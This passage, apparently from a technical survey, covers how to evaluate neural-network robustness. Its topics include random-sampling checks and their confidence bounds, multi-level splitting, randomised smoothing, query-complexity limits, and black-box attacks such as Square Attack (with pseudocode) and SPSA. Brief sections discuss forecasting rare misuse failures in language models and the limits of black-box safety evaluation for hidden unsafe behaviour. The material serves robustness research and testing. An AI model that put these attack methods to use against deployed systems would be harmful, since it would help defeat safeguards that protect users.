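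Even with that much uncertainty, the formula implies that 100,000 random draws will often produce no hits on a network that PGD defeats easily. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for example, has no defence and has an error 0.12 from the image. At the l2 budget of 0.5, the hit probability is around 10⁻⁴⁰. Under l∞ at 8/255, corner noise behaves like Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 and hits about once in 15,000 draws, while uniform noise hits about once in 58 billion. If the boundary were 0.16 away instead, corner noise would need about six million draws per hit.

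Larger noise is more informative because it causes errors often enough that the test doesn't depend on finding a rare one within the perturbation budget. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences already known to rely on gradient masking, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, and random resizing and padding. None did better in Gaussian noise than the undefended network.

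Accuracy under random noise can also make a network look less robust to adversarial perturbations than it is. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small l∞ perturbations, yet it classified 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Mądry's network thresholds its input, which breaks the assumption of a flat decision boundary.

One of Ford and colleagues' results needs no such assumption. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for any classifier with error rate μ on noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The original image may still be far from any error, because the bound covers only the noisy copies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar bound for data spread over a sphere of high dimension d, where many points are within a distance of order 1/√d of an error.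 It adds that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images are not spread out this way.

### Where random sampling wins and what it misses

Random sampling estimates how much of the ε-ball is adversarial, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the ball contains any adversarial point. On a smooth network with working gradients, gradient-based attacks are far more effective than sampling at finding such points. Sampling has an advantage when adversarial points fill a reasonable share of the ball and the gradients do not lead to them.

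The earlier defence that rounds every input number to the nearest tenth shows how this can happen. PGD cannot leave its random starting point, so ten restarts amount to ten random samples. The rounding also makes the noise stronger. Corner noise of 8/255 pushes about 31% of the input numbers over a rounding threshold, and each of those then changes by a full 0.1, which raises the standard deviation per number from 0.031 to 0.056. If the network behind the rounding has a flat boundary 0.12 away, the hit probability, averaged over images, rises from one in 15,000 to about one in 60. A few hundred draws would then expose the weakness that PGD missed.

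Without that kind of amplification, random sampling succeeds against a network with masked gradients only if the distance to the boundary is at most about 1/13 of the perturbation budget under l2, or 1/10 for corner noise under l∞. Random sampling will therefore miss gradient masking on a moderately vulnerable network.

Random sampling is even less likely to hit thin or compact adversarial regions. In 3,072 dimensions, the biggest ball that fits inside an l2 ε-ball without covering the original image has half its radius, and so only 2^−3,072 of its volume. Carlini and colleagues give a milder example, in which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. The defence in the previous section that withstood random sampling but misclassified more images under AutoAttack fits this pattern.

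Multi-level splitting measures very small hit probabilities better than waiting for a hit, because it breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method first estimates how often noise pushes the network part of the way towards an error, then how often noise that got that far goes further, and repeats this until it reaches an error. Twenty stages with a one-in-ten chance each can measure a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The method needs a measure of progress towards an error, such as the class scores, and when it finds no error, its conclusion that none exists is still only a statistical estimate.

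### How many queries any attack needs

An attacker who learns from earlier answers can usually do much better than independent sampling, but not when bad inputs are scattered with no pattern. Srivastava (2026) analyses this case in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, which concerns hidden unsafe behaviour in AI systems. Each query has the same chance p of finding a bad input, whatever the earlier answers were. Any sequence of m queries, even an adaptive one, therefore succeeds with probability at most mp. Independent sampling comes close to this bound when mp is small, so no black-box method does much better. The image classifiers above differ because averaging their errors reveals the direction of the boundary.

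*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves a related bound for attacks on language models: the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information that each answer can reveal. The same reasoning explains why random noise reveals so little about an image classifier. If the label changes once in 100,000 draws, observing whether it changed provides about 0.0002 bits per draw.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries a label-only attacker needs for a 99% chance of doing at least half as well as the best white-box attacker. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After its queries, it must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input.

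The central argument is a counting one. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can distinguish at most 2^q cases, so it chooses among at most 2^q rules. Suppose each rule works against at most a fraction P of the classifiers that training could have produced. Succeeding 99% of the time then requires 2^q · P ≥ 0.99, or

q ≥ log₂(0.99/P).

If P is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Classifiers whose boundaries vary a lot between training sets have a smaller P, so the minimum number of queries is higher.

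The size of the bound depends on the classifier. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on a simple two-dimensional task, Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who must come close to the white-box optimum needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training points. Against a straight-line classifier on the same task, the attacker should need only a constant number, since two binary searches locate the line. They also studied data on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. When the errors form a single cap in an unknown direction, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d, and that many are enough. Their extension to the more complicated error regions of an actual quadratic network rests partly on conjecture.

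They give a more general bound for classifiers that are accurate but vulnerable, which assumes that no input is much more likely than average to be misclassified. If errors are spread evenly, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs and attackable on all of them is guaranteed to withstand only about five queries. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which other researchers estimated for a quadratic network on the spheres task, raises the guarantee to about 64 queries if half the inputs are attackable. Both numbers are far below the 100,000 draws of the random-sampling check. The bound therefore allows for efficient black-box attacks, though it cannot show that they exist for a given network.

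Proving robustness from queries alone is harder. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a finite number of queries is enough to certify robustness for some classes of classifier, but that no finite number is enough for some simple classes.

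## What a run without a hit can support

Suppose a researcher draws 100,000 random perturbations of an image and the network classifies every one correctly. This result supports a fairly precise conclusion only about how often that kind of noise fools the network on that image, although papers often report it as a sign of robustness.

### The chance of at least one hit

If each draw hits with probability p, independently of the others, then N draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

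1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. With 1/p draws the chance is only 63%. Getting it up to 95% takes about 3/p draws.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a run without a hit. Setting (1 − p)^N to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is almost exactly 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. If p were larger, N misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the researcher can state with 95% confidence that p ≤ 3/N.

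| Draws, all misses (N) | 95% upper bound on p | 99.9% upper bound on p | Chance of a hit if p = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of a hit if p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 95% | 26% |

The one-in-a-billion failure that Carlini and colleagues describe is far outside this range, and a million trials would almost certainly miss it. A 95% chance of detecting it takes three billion trials, or about three and a half days per image at 10,000 images a second. Such low hit probabilities are not unusual. By the flat-boundary formula, l2 noise ten times as long as the distance to a CIFAR-10 boundary hits that boundary with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so 300,000 draws would produce a hit less than 0.5% of the time.

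The 95% means that a researcher who applies the method to many images will, on average, state a false bound for at most one in twenty. The probability that p is below 3/N for a particular image is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common vulnerable images are.

If 100 images get N draws each and none gets a hit, the sum of their 100 hit probabilities is at most 3/N with 95% confidence. At N = 300,000, the average hit probability is then at most 10⁻⁷, though a single image could account for the whole sum and have a hit probability of 10⁻⁵. If some images do get hits and the researcher wants a bound for each of the others, each bound has to be looser, about 7.6/N, for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

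The bound also applies only to the noise distribution that the researcher sampled. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, the formula gave one hit in 58 billion draws for uniform noise and one in 15,000 for corner noise. A run of 300,000 uniform draws would almost certainly produce no hits and would correctly support p ≤ 10⁻⁵ for uniform noise, but the same number of corner draws would produce about 20 hits.

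### Rarely fooled and never fooled

A run without a hit supports the claim that a random perturbation rarely fools the network, meaning that p is small. Researchers call this property probabilistic robustness. Robust accuracy measures a stricter property, that no perturbation within the budget fools the network, and no finite number of draws can establish it.

To see why, take any network that has survived N draws, and change its answer in a region that none of the draws landed in. The new network has exactly the same results on those draws, but it has an adversarial example. A larger N doesn't help, because a region with hit probability 1/(100N) still escapes 99% of runs. The region can even have no volume at all, for instance if the network errs only when two input numbers are exactly equal, and then continuous noise never lands in it. (Real image files allow only finitely many pictures,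 but with up to 10^3,780 of them in the ε-ball, a 95% chance of drawing the only adversarial one would take three times that many draws.)

The gap between the two claims is large in practice. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 models, measuring accuracy under random noise and under attack. The table shows four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For images that the network classified correctly without noise, the noise column gives the average share of uniform noise draws of size 0.03 that left the label unchanged.

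| Training | Correct under random noise | Correct under 20-step PGD | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.64% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 99.12% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| On the worst noise draws | 98.67% | 33.45% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 99.63% | 49.46% | 46.34% |

All four networks look excellent under noise, although three have no robust accuracy. The network in the third row is the most worrying for anyone using noise as a check, because a researcher who had only its noise and PGD results would conclude that it was robust on a third of the images. The C&W attack, which uses a different loss, also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

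Individual images vary a lot around these averages. For the standard network, about 10% of the correctly classified images had a hit probability above 1%, and about 5% had one above 10%. Random sampling would find adversarial examples for those images within a few hundred draws. A sampling check can therefore find many adversarial examples even when the average is 97.64%, and a paper that reports only the average leaves out the variation between images, which is the useful part.

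The distance to the nearest adversarial example and the proportion of nearby inputs that are adversarial can rank networks in opposite orders. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial example further away, but most of the region beyond the boundary is adversarial. The second has a closer adversarial example, but its adversarial region is much smaller. An attacker would prefer the second classifier, while random noise causes more errors in the first.

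Which claim matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Webb and colleagues argue that many applications can tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that failures are rarer than some threshold. That is reasonable for sensor noise but, as they acknowledge, does not protect against someone who is looking for a failure. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training generally improved robustness to both noise and attack, while training on noise barely improved robustness to attack.

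### Why a shrinking limit weakens the bound

The 3/N bound assumes that all N draws come from one distribution chosen in advance. A search with a shrinking distortion limit violates both conditions.

Suppose the search cuts its limit by 5% after each hit and stops after 100,000 consecutive misses. That run doesn't by itself justify reporting that p ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the final limit. The draws before the last hit don't count towards this bound, since they came from larger distortions. The last 100,000 draws come from the right distribution, but the search selected that limit because it produced a long run of misses.

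This selection can make the bound wrong most of the time. Suppose the true hit probability is just above 3 × 10⁻⁵ at every limit the search tries. At each limit, the search has nearly a 5% chance of missing 100,000 times in a row and stopping with a false bound. Getting from 32/255 to 8/255 takes 28 cuts, so the chance of a false stop along the way is about 76%.

A fresh run solves the problem. The researcher keeps the final limit fixed, draws N new perturbations there, and applies the 3/N bound if they all miss. The earlier draws determined the limit, but they do not affect the new ones. If a new draw hits, the researcher has found another adversarial example. Lowering the limit and trying another fresh run brings the selection problem back, unless the researcher planned for repeated runs. A researcher who plans for up to 28 runs can give each one 1/28 of the permitted error, which loosens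 the bound from 3/N to 6.3/N.

For a robustness claim at a stated ε, the fresh run should use that ε. If the search has already found an adversarial example within the budget, the image needs no bound.

When a run does find an adversarial example, the smallest distortion found is a valid upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, regardless of the search method.

### Stopping early

Checking results during a run can invalidate some confidence bounds, but the bound 3/N for a run without a hit remains valid. It is false only if N is larger than 3/p, where p is the true probability of a hit, and the chance of drawing that many samples without a hit is at most 5%, no matter how often the researcher checks. A researcher can therefore extend a run of misses from 100,000 draws to 300,000 and state the tighter bound.

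Once there are hits and the aim is to estimate p, looking early does matter. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, warns that standard tests fail for a team that "watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving an interval after every sample and limiting the chance that any of these intervals is wrong. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) builds one by updating the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. The update at 2^k samples is allowed an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities never add up to more than the total permitted error α, however long the run goes on.

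This flexibility makes the bound looser. At 131,072 samples without a hit and α = 0.05, the schedule gives a bound of 8.7/N, nearly three times the simple one. The schedule is worth using when hits are possible and the researcher wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but not for a check that would end at the first hit anyway.

Other sequential tests check only whether p is below a threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues' tool, PROVERO, begins with tests that need few samples and can settle the question when p is far from θ. It divides the permitted error among all the tests it might run. In their example, θ is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.001 and the permitted error is 1%. Estimating p directly to that precision takes more than 55 million samples. If p is 0.3, PROVERO can reject the claim that p is below θ after 4,246 samples.

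The saving disappears when a network has no hits. To distinguish p = 0 from p = θ with error δ, any test based on independent draws needs enough draws N that (1 − θ)^N ≤ δ, which is the 3/N rule again. For θ = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 5%, that is about 300,000 draws. PROVERO's formula for this case, 2 ln(1/δ)/θ, gives about 600,000 because it relies on a looser inequality. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applies a similar sequential test to compilers for neural networks. After each batch, it uses a share of the error budget to compute an exact interval, and it can end without a verdict.

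Baluta and colleagues also used PROVERO to search for the largest perturbation size at which the density of adversarial examples stays below a chosen threshold. They report that this size correlated strongly with the distortions that white-box attacks needed. Flat decision boundaries would produce such a correlation, because random samples hit adversarial examples more often when the boundary is closer. The correlation is a reason to expect sampling to rank ordinary networks sensibly, but the two measures should diverge on a network with masked gradients.

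### Multi-level splitting

Measuring a small p with independent draws takes many samples. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the number needed for a given relative accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/p. A standard error of 10% of p requires 100/p draws, which is 100 billion for p = 10⁻⁹.

Multi-level splitting, which the previous section introduced, replaces the rare event with a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues measure progress by the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It is negative while the network is right and reaches zero at an error. Their method works like this:

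1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level that the best tenth of the copies reach, and record the probability 0.1.
3. Discard the other copies, then duplicate the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ε-ball or takes the margin below the level. This spreads the duplicates out.
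5. Return to step 2 with the new copies. When the level reaches zero, record the share of copies that are adversarial and multiply all the recorded probabilities together.

The method can reach a hit with probability 10⁻⁹ in nine stages, each with a pass probability of 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the margin of a noisy copy follows a normal distribution, and the nine levels lie 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 and 6.0 standard deviations above the average, with the last level being a hit. With N = 10,000, about 1,000 copies pass the first level. The method duplicates and moves them, and about 1,000 of the resulting 10,000 pass the second.

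With M = 1,000, the eight rounds of moves between the nine stages take about 80 million queries. If the moves make the copies fully independent, each stage adds 9/N to the relative variance, so the final standard error is √(81/10,000), or 9%. Direct sampling would need about 120 billion queries for the same precision. Even so, 80 million queries for one image is more than the 30 million that the standard random-sampling check uses for a hundred images.

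If the network has no adversarial examples in the ball, the level never reaches zero, so the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

The first experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network can violate 172 of the 500 properties tested and cannot violate the other 328. Splitting gave the right answer on all 500. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, even though counterexamples existed. Splitting took about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

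They then tried splitting on image classifiers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small networks and ten test images, splitting agreed with direct sampling wherever 5 billion draws were enough to get an estimate. CIFAR-10 needed more moves per stage than MNIST for similar accuracy. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while 5 million direct draws took about an hour. The agreement supports the splitting estimates only for hit probabilities that direct sampling can reach. For rarer events, the evidence is that the estimates stabilized as M increased.

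Another experiment tracked an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training for provable robustness at ε = 0.1. The minimum probability was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Hit probabilities at ε = 0.2 fell during training, but at ε = 0.3 the network started to become less robust again after about 20 rounds. The share of images whose hit probability fell below the minimum is an upper bound on the share that are robust. The training method's certificates give a lower bound, but computing them at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 took more memory than was available.

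Splitting doesn't need gradients, but it needs scores that rise on the way to an error. If the copies around an adversarial region have unremarkable margins, the method discards them and continues with copies elsewhere. If a defence rounds its output scores, many copies tie and the level can stop advancing. Webb and colleagues found that keeping too large a share of copies at each stage biased the estimate. Cohen and colleagues, whose work the next part describes, chose not to use splitting because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

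Importance sampling is another way to measure small probabilities. It draws noise centred near the most likely errors and corrects for this by weighting each result. Bai and colleagues proved that their version is efficient for networks built from piecewise-linear parts, under Gaussian noise. It must first find all the relevant nearby errors by solving a series of optimisation problems that use the network's weights. Missing one can make the estimate badly wrong, and a sampling check adds little once they have all been found.

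Recent work tries to give guarantees about the probability itself. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps a required margin with at least a stated probability under small Gaussian noise. It divides the problem into cases until it can decide, and its results matched the known answers on two toy networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output by enclosing the safe and unsafe parts of the input space. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) takes a simpler black-box approach and estimates, with high probability, how large a network's mean squared error can get under a given amount of noise. A guarantee that errors have probability below 10⁻⁶ is stronger than a confidence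 bound, but an adversarial example can still exist.

### Randomised smoothing

Random sampling can certify that no small perturbation changes a classifier's answer, provided that the classifier is itself an average over random noise. Randomised smoothing builds such a classifier, g, from an ordinary network f. For an image x, g returns the class that f chooses most often when x has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to it:

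g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η is the noise.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move x to change g's answer. If f returns the top class on at least a fraction p_A of noisy copies, and p_A is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within l2 distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

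Moving the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much of its share the top class can lose. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, where the share falls to one half at distance R. Ford and colleagues' distance estimate uses the same formula but requires a flat boundary, whereas the theorem for g holds for any f.

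To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then draw 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower bound on p_A. The second batch has to be new because the first was used to choose which class to test. A shrinking search needs a fresh run for the same reason.

If all 100,000 copies get the same label and the permitted error α is 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/N), or 0.99993, and the certified radius is 3.8σ. This many samples can't certify a larger radius, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A million samples would certify only about 4.3σ.

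With 99.9% confidence, the same run therefore shows that f's hit probability under this noise is at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, and that no perturbation shorter than 3.8σ changes g's answer. But f may still have adversarial examples arbitrarily close to x, and may even misclassify x itself. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 13.9 away from the original, so the samples hardly ever test f near x.

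Switching to g isn't enough to turn an existing random-sampling check into a useful certificate. With Gaussian noise at σ = 8/255, a run of 100,000 without a hit certifies an l2 radius of 0.12, about a quarter of the standard budget. More noise gives a larger radius, but f then has to be accurate on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on such images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images and certifiably right on 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44% and certifiably right on 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card. The deployed system also has to be g, so every prediction requires running f many times.

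### Forecasting rare failures in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because they test with hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing a model to users who send billions. A thousand test queries without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3 in 1,000, which could still mean 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from such a test by measuring the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. Like the margin in multi-level splitting, this probability shows how close a query came to causing a failure. They convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q). Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the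 ten highest scores and extend it to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 in tests of misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. They tested it on sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample, always with queries from the same source. They did not test it on users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A straight line fitted to ten points also cannot show whether the tail bends further out.

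## Searches that learn from each query

Random sampling discards most of what the network returns. If a draw cuts the probability of the correct class from 90% to 55%, the network still classifies the image correctly, so the draw counts as a miss and the next one starts again from the original image. A search can instead build on such near misses.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names two common ways for an attack to learn from class scores: estimating the gradient from queries, and random search, which proposes random changes and keeps those that help. An attack that sees only labels can't tell whether a change has brought an image closer to being misclassified, so it starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and works back towards the original.

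### Keeping what helps

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, trace random search to Rastrigin, who introduced it in 1963. Each step draws a random change δ, adds it to the current input x, and keeps whichever of the two inputs has the lower loss L:

x ← whichever of x and x + δ gives the smaller L.

The loss here is a number that falls as the network gets closer to a mistake. Rastrigin sampled the changes from a sphere of fixed radius, and later versions of the method differ mainly in how they sample the changes.

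A linear example shows how much this rule gains over independent draws. Suppose the scores are a linear function of a CIFAR-10 image and the attacker has an l∞ budget of ε. The search starts at any corner of the ε-ball, where every number in the image has changed by +ε or −ε. It then flips the sign of one change at a time, keeping each flip that moves the network closer to a mistake. After trying each of the 3,072 numbers once, the search reaches the worst corner. An independent draw would land on that corner with probability 2^−3,072.

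In a real network the flips interact, so the search can get stuck at a perturbation that no single flip improves. Flipping one number at a time is also slow. Designing a good random search therefore mostly means choosing which changes to propose.

### Square Attack, line by line

Square Attack proposes squares of a single colour. Its l∞ version works like this:

```
x̂    ← x + vertical stripes of ±ε, clipped to valid pixel values
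lead ← score of correct class − highest other score, at x̂
repeat up to N times, stopping once lead < 0:
    h     ← side of the square, from the schedule
    S     ← a random square of h × h pixels
    x̂′    ← x̂ with every change inside S reset to +ε or −ε
            (one random sign per colour channel), then clipped
    lead′ ← the same difference in scores, at x̂′
    if lead′ < lead:
        x̂ ← x̂′ and lead ← lead′
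return x̂
```

**The loss**, usually called the margin loss, is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is negative exactly when the network is wrong. Square Attack only compares values of this loss, so multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, provided it receives the raw scores. This is why it still worked when oversized scores made the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

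**The stripes** are one pixel wide and run the full height of the picture, each with a random colour. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks (image networks that slide small filters across the picture) particularly sensitive to them. On VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet network, the median successful attack took one query at ε = 0.05, and the stripes alone fooled the network on about half the images. A random-sampling check could include random stripes among its draws without using more queries.

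The squares keep almost every number at the edge of its permitted range, because successful l∞ perturbations usually lie at the corners of the ε-ball. The original algorithm adds or subtracts 2ε inside the square and clips the result to the ball. The perturbation there becomes +ε or −ε whatever it was before, so a later square can overwrite an earlier mistake.

The acceptance rule is strict, so a proposal that leaves the lead unchanged uses a query and has no other effect. Some defences exploit this by adding noise to the scores or rounding them.

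Under l2, ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a larger change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere. The l2 version of the attack picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed room to change the other, so the total length stays at ε.

### The schedule of square sizes

The side of the square depends on p, the share of the image's pixels that one proposal alters. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For an image w pixels wide, the side is √p · w, rounded to a whole number. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels with a starting p of 0.05 gives:

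| Up to query | Share altered (p) | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

The first proposals each change 2,500 pixels, and the last ones each change nine. Large squares make quick progress at the start, but once the perturbation is fairly good, changing a large area usually makes it worse.

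For other query limits, the schedule stretches or shrinks in proportion. A run with a limit of 500 therefore differs from the first 500 queries of a run with a limit of 5,000, so a researcher has to choose the limit in advance.

AutoAttack uses a different schedule. It starts with p = 0.8 and allows 5,000 queries, but keeps the halving points of a 10,000-query run. On a CIFAR-10 image, its squares shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4 by the end of the run. Under the original schedule, with the usual CIFAR-10 setting of p = 0.3, they shrink from 18 pixels wide to 1.

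In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) compared the original schedule with AutoAttack's at equal query limits. At 5,000 queries, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 50.8% robust accuracy under the original schedule and 53.6% under AutoAttack's. On a robust ImageNet network with a limit of 500 queries, AutoAttack's schedule made the attack stronger, with robust accuracy of 50.6% under the original schedule and 45.2% under AutoAttack's. The schedule alone can therefore change measured robustness by a few percentage points.

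They also trained a small controller to choose each square's size and colour from the number of queries used and the recent success rate. It learned to shrink the squares more slowly while proposals were succeeding. Across 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks, measured robust accuracy averaged 4.3 percentage points lower with the controller than with the better hand-made schedule at 500 queries, but only 0.4 points lower at 5,000. For someone testing their own network, running the standard attack for longer is simpler. Even with the controller, measured robust accuracy was 49.8% on the network above, compared with its listed 43.21%, so a good black-box search doesn't replace white-box attacks.

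### Which parts of the design matter

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts of the attack by changing them separately. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 queries. In the table, "scattered pixels" means pixels chosen at random across the image, as many as the square would have.

| Shape altered | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
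|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square cuts the average from 401 to 153, and also giving the square a uniform colour cuts it to 73. Using a uniform colour without the square only cuts it to 339.

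If each pixel in a square changes with an independent random sign, the effects on the score mostly cancel out, as they do in random corner noise. If the gradient is about the same across a square of side h, changing the whole square by one uniform colour moves the score roughly h times as far as independent signs would. Squares suit convolutional networks because the filters are small squares, and a square fits more of them inside a given area than any other shape.

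Every version in the table fooled the network on every image, so the experiment measures how many queries each version needs on a network with no defence. It can't show which version would find more adversarial examples on a robust network, or whether the same choices suit networks that don't use convolutions.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a form of random search converges. For a smooth loss and small enough steps, the smallest expected gradient length over T steps shrinks as 1/√T. The proof requires that proposals overlap enough, on average, with every possible direction. It also assumes that the search is not clipped to the ε-ball or to valid pixel values.

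The version of the attack with independent signs, which averaged 153 queries, meets the overlap condition, but the final version, which works best in practice, does not, so the theorem does not cover it. Suppose the loss depends on a checkerboard pattern in which neighbouring pixels have opposite effects. A uniform 2 × 2 square covers two pixels of each kind, so its effects cancel whatever its colour.

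Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees that the search finds a point with almost no gradient, which need not be an adversarial example. If the network's gradients have vanished, the starting point is already such a point, so the evidence that random search gets past gradient masking has to come from experiments.

### Estimating a gradient from finite steps

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses queries to estimate a gradient and then follows it much as PGD would. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack that minimises the same margin loss:

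1. Draw n random directions v, each a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per input number.
2. For each direction, query the network at x + cv and x − cv, where c is a small fixed probe size, and compute v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)]/(2c).
3. Average the n results, and move x a short way in the opposite direction.
4. Bring x back into the ε-ball if it has left, and repeat.

Each round takes 2n queries, made in n pairs. One pair measures only how steeply the loss changes along one random line, but averaging many pairs cancels much of the noise and gives an estimate of the gradient.

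If the loss is linear near x, the cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). For a CIFAR-10 image and n = 100, the cosine is 0.18, so the average is a poor estimate of the gradient. Still, an l2 step along the average crosses a flat boundary if the step is 5.6 times as long as the distance to the boundary. Random sampling needed a step 13 times as long as that distance and 100,000 draws, whereas this estimate takes 200 queries.

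The probe size c makes SPSA useful against masked gradients. For example, the loss z + 0.01 · sin(1,000z), with a single input z, rises steadily with z apart from ripples only 0.01 high. Its derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1,000z), which is negative at 47% of points, so a gradient-based attack often goes the wrong way. With c = 0.05, the probes are far enough apart for the overall slope to outweigh the ripples, and the finite difference always lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

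The same applies to the defence that rounds each input number to the nearest tenth. Probes with c = 0.01 push about a fifth of the numbers across a rounding threshold, which is enough to produce a signal. If c is too small, SPSA has the same problems as the true gradient, and if c is too large, SPSA blurs out real features of the loss. Uesato and colleagues cite a proof that SPSA can reach the global minimum under certain conditions, but acknowledge that neural networks don't meet them exactly.

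They considered the choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant, which is reasonable when queries are plentiful, but the choice has a large effect on how many queries an attack needs. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison on the ordinary ResNet-50, Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack designed to save queries, averaged 727 queries and failed on 1.4% of images, while Square Attack averaged 73 queries and failed on none.

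### The Boundary Attack

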